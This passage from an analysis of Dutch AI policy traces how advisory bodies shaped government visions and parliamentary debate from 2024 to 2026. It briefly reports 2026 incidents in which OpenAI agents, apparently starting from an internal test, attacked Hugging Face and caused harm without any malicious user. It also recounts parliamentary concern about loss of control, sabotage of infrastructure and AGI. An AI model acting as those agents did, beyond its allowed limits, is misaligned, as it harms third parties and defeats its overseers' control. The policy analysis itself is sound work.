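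None of the three futures covers science done entirely by AI, though companies were already working on this when the project began. In April 2025 an AI conference accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, after reviewers assessed them without knowing who had written them (Undark, *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, 2026). People had helped Carl to varying degrees. By December 2026, Baijens (2026) was describing linked agents that take over every step of research as a reality in *De wetenschapper krijgt een nieuwe rol*. Erica Celine Yu, a philosopher at Tilburg University, asked him whether enough trained scientists would be left to check the growing number of publications.

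The omission is more serious because Carl does research on AI. Systems like it might speed up the development of the technology whose role in 2040 the institute was trying to imagine. The project's definition of generative AI, which it took from the 2023 scan, still includes a user who asks for something.

Dangerous knowledge does not come up in the three futures, the note for the meeting or the report of the discussion, and it is not one of the seven themes of the final report. Yet the institute mentions in its note that generative AI can work with protein structures and chemical compounds, and in 2023 it had written about chatbots that give advice on dangerous chemicals. A system that helps biologists find out why a virus spreads easily could also help someone who wants to cause harm make the virus more contagious.

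*Accelerating science* includes some safeguards that might apply. Funders watch a project's social risks, and an independent ethics committee follows researchers' choices as they make them. These safeguards would cover scientists at public institutions, who are not the people most likely to misuse such knowledge.

### Futures that nobody wants

The method helps explain these gaps. The institute asked stakeholders what they hoped for, which did not direct them to risks such as an epidemic or a scientific literature that no human can check. Participants could mention these risks as drawbacks of a desirable future, as the institute did with nearer-term harms, but no table had the task of working out how to prevent them. The only unwanted future that the organisers put to the group was one with too little AI.

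A study by Germany's science council, the Wissenschaftsrat, also looks ahead to 2040, but its four scenarios all have drawbacks, as taz's *Wissenschaftsrat* reports. In one, AI has reduced the number of scientists everywhere. In the darkest, a few technology companies control the data and digital tools of research, and only they know which projects promise the highest return, so other work has little chance of funding. The Rathenau Instituut also names dependence on such companies as a risk, but in its desirable futures Europe has largely overcome it.

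Another weakness of starting from what people want is that some features of the three futures are beyond Dutch control. In shared science, open-source models dominate research worldwide and companies lose their privileged access to computing power. In craft science, the European Union adopts Dutch standards. The measures from the March meeting mostly concern job profiles, training, codes of conduct and funding. No chain of steps leads from a new job profile at a Dutch university to large technology companies losing their advantage. Backcasting, strictly applied, should have exposed this gap, because the method involves working out what must happen first.

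The institute could have used the same method on an undesirable future. The experts might have started with an epidemic caused by a virus designed with AI and reasoned back to checks on who orders synthetic DNA, or to limits on the biological data that developers put into open models. Neither measure follows from any of the three desirable futures. Two of them favor openness instead, since accelerating science depends on publicly accessible datasets and shared science depends on open models that anyone can use.

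## How far the two bodies shaped Dutch AI strategy, 2024 to 2026

Between January 2024 and November 2026 the Dutch government published a vision on generative AI, an international AI strategy and a vision on AI in general. *Mission AI* and the Rathenau Instituut's scan came out before all three, so ministers could have drawn on them for each one.

### Three tests of influence

There are three ways to test whether they did, from strong to weak:

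- *A recommendation adopted with credit.* The government does something specific that an adviser proposed, and names the adviser.
- *A citation.* The government refers to an adviser's work, whether or not it follows the advice.
- *Shared vocabulary.* The government uses a term that it probably took from the adviser.

Even the first test is imperfect, because a ministry may ask for advice it already intends to follow. A citation shows that an official knew of the report, but officials also cite reports to make a decision look well founded or to defend inaction. A government can adopt a report's terms without its argument, as the cabinet did with "AI identity" in its 2022 response.

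The tests can also miss influence. Twelve officials came to the workshop for the Rathenau scan, and any of them could have taken an idea back to the ministry without citing it. If a document fails all three tests, influence is unproven but still possible. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because almost everyone who advises European governments on AI wants it to be human-centred and wants less dependence on American companies. A minister who writes the same could have got the idea from any of them.

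### The generative AI vision of January 2024

State Secretary Van Huffelen and two ministers sent the Dutch government's vision on generative AI to the House on 18 January 2024, six weeks after the Rathenau Instituut published its scan. In their covering letter, *Kamerbrief bij overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI* (2024), they write that generative AI must serve human well-being, prosperity, sustainability, justice and safety, and must respect public values at all times. The letter came with a list of parliamentary motions and ministers' promises that the vision was meant to fulfil, wholly or in part, so some of the vision's contents go back to earlier demands from parliament.

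The scan is a likely source for some of the vision's wording. Members of parliament who questioned the government about the vision quoted the terms "production tool" and "problem solver" from it. These distinctive labels are two of the four roles assigned to generative AI in the scan. The finished scan had only six weeks to influence the vision, but the ministry that had requested it also worked on the vision. The shared labels describe what the technology does and are not policy recommendations.

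The Tweede Kamer's committee for digital affairs submitted its questions on 16 February, and Van Huffelen answered on 27 June. Her answers show more clearly how the government used the scan. She cites it on the opportunities of generative AI in education, such as summaries, lesson plans and material adapted to each pupil. She also accepts its conclusion that generative AI may create new risks in the production and spread of disinformation.

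A third citation helped the government answer a question from the pro-European party Volt. Its leader, Laurens Dassen, had got a motion passed asking for an analysis of AI's impact for each ministry, and Volt wanted to know whether the government considered it fully carried out. Van Huffelen replied that because of the motion's broad scope the government had dealt with it in several ways, and she listed the vision, the Rathenau scan and a request to another council for advice. The scan thus replaced part of the work that Dassen had wanted the ministries to do themselves.

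Volt also wrote that, according to the scan, existing policy did not do enough about discrimination, competition, working conditions, safety and disinformation. Van Huffelen replied that the institute had called it a "real possibility" that existing and announced policy would fall short, and had asked the government and politicians to examine where it needed tightening. She was right about the wording. But in the passage she quoted, the institute also wrote that action is necessary, and the action she offered consisted largely of existing laws and plans.

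This exchange comes closest to passing the strong test. Asked about the scan's main recommendation, to review policy and tighten it where necessary, Van Huffelen pointed to a part of the vision called "closely following all developments". That part includes continuous monitoring of the legal framework, and she promised a monitor of how public bodies use generative AI. Monitoring can reveal that a law is inadequate, but a review would have required the government to judge whether each law was adequate. Van Huffelen also credited the scan five months after the vision, in reply to a question about the scan, so her answer doesn't prove that the scan prompted the monitoring.

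The call for restraint had less effect. The members for GroenLinks-PvdA, a left-wing alliance, argued for some restraint and said the market should be strictly regulated before the opportunities were fully used. Van Huffelen mainly pointed to the AI Act and existing tools for public bodies, such as an assessment of how an algorithm affects human rights. The government was also preparing small trials of generative AI in public services, for instance to answer frequently asked questions or point people to benefits they are entitled to. Small trials are compatible with restraint, but she did not present them as a response to the institute's advice.

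The institute may have had more effect on members of parliament than on ministers. Directly after asking about the scan, Volt asked Van Huffelen almost the same question as the institute had about what "intervening" would mean for the proposed rapid response team. She replied that an advisory body has no powers to intervene. By then the plan had shrunk to a possible group of experts in continuous dialogue with the government, and three ministries were still exploring it.

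This group would have followed new developments, as the WRR's rejected coordination centre was meant to do, but the similarity is no evidence that the WRR's idea had survived. Van Huffelen does not mention the centre, and the group would have brought in outside experts rather than government organisations.

### What the ministers said about existential risk

Volt also thought the vision paid too little attention to the existential risk of AI. It asked the government to reflect on this risk and add it to the text, citing an opinion article in the newspaper *NRC*. Volt knew about the Rathenau scan, since its next question was about it, but evidently found the article more useful on this subject.

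Van Huffelen cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts and reported that a majority put the chance of human extinction above 5 per cent. She added that there was little agreement on the precise probability or on when such dangers might arise. The cabinet acknowledged the long-term threats from AI systems and wanted its policy to address them without neglecting other risks. In October 2022 it had still written of unfounded fears and doomsday scenarios.

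The survey shows that concern about extinction extends beyond a few eccentrics, but it can't establish how likely extinction is, because researchers may be wrong about the future of their field. The Rathenau Instituut's box on general AI had included no such figure. Van Huffelen cited neither adviser on the one subject where the cabinet had clearly changed its mind since the WRR's report.

She argued that measures against different risks often overlap. Research can make models more transparent and safer, countries can agree on standards, and governments can monitor what AI systems are able to do. She wrote that the cabinet was already doing all this. Her argument avoids the choice between present and future victims that complicates much of the debate. But it was also convenient for the government, which could acknowledge a threat to humanity without adding any measures to the vision.

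The main safeguard Van Huffelen named was the AI Act, with its rules on "systemic risks". Companies must try to bypass their own models' safety mechanisms in a protected environment and, she said, must also explicitly weigh existential risks. The European AI Office can investigate and take a model off the market.

She noted that the act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes or only for research and innovation. The research exception has looked more important since the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test inside OpenAI, though lawyers may disagree about whether the exception would cover such a test.

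GroenLinks-PvdA asked what the Netherlands was doing about AGI. The cabinet replied that scientists agreed AGI did not exist yet but disagreed about whether and when it would. If a model showed signs of AGI, the cabinet said, the resulting dangers would count as systemic risks, which the provider would have to identify and reduce. The company that built the model would therefore make the first judgement.

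The Dutch government could do little to check that judgement. Its AI validation team advised policymakers and built tools to measure things such as bias, but could not force developers to disclose anything. The data protection authority could demand information, but only about systems that process personal data.

The cabinet was more careful about open models than the Rathenau Instituut had been. Its rule was "open source, unless". It explained that nobody has central control over changes to an open model, so people with bad intentions can remove its safety mechanisms. It therefore wanted officials to consider how robust those mechanisms are and how much damage misuse could do.

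The members for NSC, a centrist party founded in 2023, gave the most detailed warning. They thought a general intelligence that adapts and evolves might cause people to lose control of technology, with consequences ranging from disruption to a threat to human existence. They mentioned sabotage of vital infrastructure, mass surveillance and a collapse of reliable information. Because most of the development takes place abroad, they wanted a risk-based international AI strategy, comparable to the Dutch international cybersecurity strategy. They also wanted the government to identify measures that would limit the damage if prevention failed, as the WRR had advised for digital disruption in 2019.

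Van Huffelen responded that the government sought a balance between opportunities and risks. She referred to the AI Act, the United Nations and the international AI safety summits. She was pleased that several companies had given other countries' safety institutes access to new models before release, but she did not propose a Dutch safety institute.

### The spread of "system technology"

The WRR's influence is clearest in the cabinet's vocabulary. In its 2022 response to the council, the cabinet agreed that AI is a "system technology". In the answers of June 2024, Van Huffelen used the term at least three times without crediting the WRR. She wrote that AI is a system technology that can help solve structural problems in health care and make the whole Dutch economy more productive, and that generative AI is a system technology that creates new problems for competition policy.

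The missing credit does not necessarily count against the WRR. People stop citing the source of a term once it enters ordinary language, and few advisory councils coin a term that does. But two of Van Huffelen's three uses concern productivity and markets, the emphasis the WRR chose the term to avoid. Replacing it with "general-purpose technology" would change little in her answers on those points.

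NSC's members used the term "system technology" more in the WRR's spirit. They wrote that AI, as a system technology, would quite possibly bring changes throughout the world that nobody could yet foresee. From this they went on to general intelligence and a possible threat to human existence. The WRR had defined the term clearly and had drawn a much calmer conclusion from the same uncertainty.

The answers name the WRR only once. When members asked how AI might restrict workers' autonomy, Van Huffelen answered that workers can feel they have less control over their work, as both the WRR and a joint report by the Rathenau Instituut and the research organisation TNO had found. She did not say which WRR report she meant, so it may not have been *Mission AI*.

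The cabinet consulted another adviser, the Social and Economic Council (SER), in which employers and unions are represented, on the wider effects on work. When it sent the generative AI vision to the House, it asked the SER about productivity, employment, income inequality and the quality of work. While it waited for that advice, the cabinet expected no large long-term loss of jobs, because employment had grown after earlier waves of technology. This reasoning resembles the way the WRR draws lessons from steam and electricity, but the footnote cites articles by labour economists, so the similarity is not evidence of the WRR's influence.

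Members of the Socialist Party objected, citing Stuart Russell's warning of enormous unemployment. The WRR had used Russell's book for its pages on badly chosen goals. Van Huffelen thought the warning needed some nuance, because AI would take over parts of jobs more often than whole jobs.

The cabinet replied to the SER on 6 November 2026. Its *Kabinetsreactie op het SER-advies over werk en AI* opens by calling AI an important building block of the new economy and a technology on which the country's future earning power depends. Five years after *Mission AI*, ministers sometimes introduced AI in terms other than the WRR's.

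### The security services and the Senate

In December 2024, the civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for security and counterterrorism (NCTV) published a joint analysis of AI. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Nicolaï, 2026) quotes their main judgement on loss of control, which was that they saw no threat to national security for the time being in the development of AI that operates autonomously and can gain control over people. They called the chance of such an effect "very small". They expected that AI's effect on national security in the following years would probably depend mainly on malicious people deliberately using it.

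This is compatible with Van Huffelen's answer six months earlier, though it sounds very different. She was writing about the long term and all of humanity, while the services were looking a few years ahead at one country. Their emphasis on hostile people resembles the WRR's recommendation on national defence, which concerned threats from other governments. The resemblance isn't a sign of the WRR's influence, because intelligence services have always concentrated on hostile people and states.

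On 25 September 2026, Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked five members of the government whether that summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents called for a new assessment. He asked whether it was still enough to look first for the person, organisation or state behind an AI threat.

His questions expose more weakness in the second part of the services' judgement than in the first. The agents did not gain control over people, so "very small" may still have been a fair estimate for the years the services had in mind. But the agents did cause harm without a malicious user, and the services had expected most of the danger to come from malicious users.

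Nicolaï also connected the problem to a draft law on the intelligence services. Under the draft, the AIVD investigates organisations and persons whose aims or activities raise a serious suspicion that they endanger the state. If an AI system unexpectedly began to attack Dutch power stations while its developer meant no harm, he asked, would the service investigate the company, its directors, the system or the computers it was running on? In their explanation of the draft, ministers acknowledge that the services have traditionally focused on persons and organisations, but they kept the wording.

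Nicolaï begins with a list of sources that includes five articles in *NRC*, OpenAI's account of the incident, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and the services' analysis. He lists no work by the WRR or the Rathenau Instituut, and had little reason to, since neither had published a study of autonomous agents as a security threat.

### The international strategy of July 2026

Three members of the government presented the international AI strategy on 3 July 2026. In its announcement, the Dutch government (2026) warns that Europe depends on a few foreign providers for its AI infrastructure, and that AI makes it easier for criminals and hostile states to attack computer networks and spread disinformation. Bicer (2026), reporting for the Anadolu news agency, describes the same dangers, which do not include loss of control.

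The government planned first to seek workable European rules and train diplomats to discuss AI, second to form coalitions with like-minded countries, and third to strengthen Europe's own AI capacity. The first plan looks like the "AI diplomacy" the WRR had recommended in 2021. But NSC had asked for an international strategy in 2024, and the Advisory Council on International Affairs had since advised on AI in foreign policy. The announcement credited none of the three, so nobody can attribute the idea to the WRR.

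The advisory council's report is the most recent of the three. In its reply of December 2025, the Dutch government described a race between the United States and China, with huge investments aimed at being first to a breakthrough such as AGI. It treated AGI mainly as something that would give its owner power over other countries. This is a serious concern for a small country, but it is separate from whether the winner could control what it had built.

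### The autumn of 2026

Advanced AI became a subject for the prime minister in September, when Stoffer, a member for the Christian party SGP, submitted questions on the 10th about its safety risks. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, and Stoffer's first question refers to news reports in which AI companies were accused of gambling with people's lives and an Anthropic employee warned that AI might exterminate humanity. The questions reached the office of the state secretary for the digital economy within weeks of the reports on the Hugging Face attack. She replied on 26 October, also on behalf of the justice minister, in Aerdts (2026), *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*.

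Dassen, whose party had asked about existential risk in 2024, proposed a Dutch AI safety institute. ANP reported on 17 September that Prime Minister Rob Jetten reacted positively. He preferred to set it up with countries such as France, the United Kingdom and Germany, which ANP said already had one. He also planned to talk to like-minded countries at the United Nations the following week about much tighter rules for AI. China and the United States, where the companies with the most capable models are based, would not take part.

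Jetten had wanted an institute, but in the November AI vision his cabinet promised only to investigate whether to establish one.

### The AI vision of 6 November 2026

In the opening of the Dutch government's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the cabinet writes that AI could profoundly change society, the economy, government and national security, and that this change is already in full swing. The vision has three pillars:

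- *Responsible development and use.* The government wants Dutch AI companies to grow more easily and public bodies to share applications that work.
- *Access to advanced technology, and security.* It wants to keep access to the best AI, depend less on a few foreign companies and protect the country better against cyberattacks and disinformation.
- *Steering the transition by public values.* It wants to help organisations apply the AI Act, teach people about AI and let citizens discuss its limits in 2027 and 2028.

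The Dutch government's news item on the vision mentions neither the WRR nor the Rathenau Instituut. This is weak evidence against their influence, because ministries seldom credit advisers in announcements, and a 28-page letter has more room for sources.

The choice of sectors is the similarity that most suggests WRR influence, though it does not prove it. In 2022 the cabinet had rejected the WRR's advice to choose fields for AI. In 2026 it wrote that the Netherlands cannot lead in every part of AI, and it concentrated on health care, energy, food production, security and high-tech industry. It also planned for public bodies to buy AI jointly more often, which is similar to the WRR's advice on purchasing.

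But the list has other possible origins. In June 2024 Van Huffelen had mentioned the National Technology Strategy, with promising applications in the chip industry, farming and food production, and the energy transition. These closely match three of the five sectors. She had also agreed with GroenLinks-PvdA that the country might specialise in a niche. The 2025 industrial policy had also set priorities. The WRR can say it was right early, but it can't show that officials changed course because of its advice unless they explain why they did.

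The cabinet still did not adopt the coordination centre or ministerial sub-council proposed by the WRR. Aerdts, a state secretary, coordinates the vision, and each ministry develops it in its own field. This arrangement hardly differs from the cabinet's 2022 offer of one state secretary.

Promises to involve citizens are harder to attribute to either body, because the Rathenau Instituut had recommended public debate, the WRR had made engagement one of its five tasks, and the generative AI vision had already planned a continuing dialogue with residents, workers and businesses. Under the new vision, people can give their opinion through a government website, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). Following the Rathenau Instituut's advice would require more, because the institute wanted people to discuss whether and where they want these systems,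 and the government would then have to act on the outcome.

Funding was also limited. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the only figure in the vision is €120 million for a European AI project, which the government had already set aside in September. The cabinet wrote that infrastructure, talent and research needed more investment but gave no amounts. Dassen called the plan "a toothless tiger". His criticism applies especially to a safety institute, which would need scarce specialists and expensive computing power to test the most capable models.

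On the same day, the cabinet answered other advisers by name, in its reply to the SER and in its *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026). The *AI Deltaplan* is a national AI strategy with specific recommendations. *Europe2031* describes a future in which Europe's AI strategy has been too unambitious or too slow. Unlike the Rathenau Instituut's study of science, it starts from a future that nobody wants.

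In an earlier letter from the 2025–2026 parliamentary session, the Dutch government also cited a wider range of sources. A footnote lists four publications from 2025: the Wennink report on future prosperity, a study by the investment fund Invest-NL, the AI Deltaplan and a position paper by a coalition of AI organisations. The list covers only 2025, so it would not include *Mission AI* or the scan. But by then ministers had newer advice to choose from, much of it about investment and Europe's place in the world.

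### Why ministers turned to advanced AI

The most specific new proposal in 2026 was the safety institute. Neither advisory body had proposed one, although the permit system that the Rathenau Instituut mentioned would have required somebody to test models. Both may have helped indirectly by making AI a normal subject of Dutch policy long before anyone proposed to test models, but that can't explain why the government considered the institute in 2026 and not in 2022.

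The incidents abroad explain the timing better. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face became known, the government announced an international strategy that didn't mention loss of control or a safety institute. By November it was looking into a safety institute. The comparison is imperfect, because one document is about diplomacy and the other about AI as a whole. The dangers the government named in its November announcement were still mainly cyberattacks, disinformation and dependence, which it had also named in July. The evidence is more direct for parliament, since Nicolaï wrote that the incidents partly prompted his questions.

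Members of parliament then turned public alarm into requests that a minister had to answer. Volt and NSC had raised loss of control in February 2024, more than two years before the agents' attack, so they were not merely reacting to it. By the strong test, Dassen deserves more credit for the safety institute than either adviser, because he proposed it and the prime minister supported it in reply to him. His success remains incomplete until the cabinet decides to establish it.

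The proposal followed examples from other European countries. Jetten wanted to cooperate with governments that already had such an institute, and Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch plan is modelled on Britain's AI Security Institute. The British example spared the Dutch government from having to invent an institution, but it can't explain the proposal's timing, since the British institute had existed since 2023 and Van Huffelen had in 2024 praised the access that companies gave to such bodies.

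An advisory report on the institute was due in December 2026. The government will have to decide whether the institute's staff should test for loss of control or concentrate on the cyberattacks and disinformation that ministers mention more often. It will also need access to models before their release, which companies have so far given voluntarily. A small country may find that access hard to obtain alone, which is a practical argument for the joint institute Jetten prefers.
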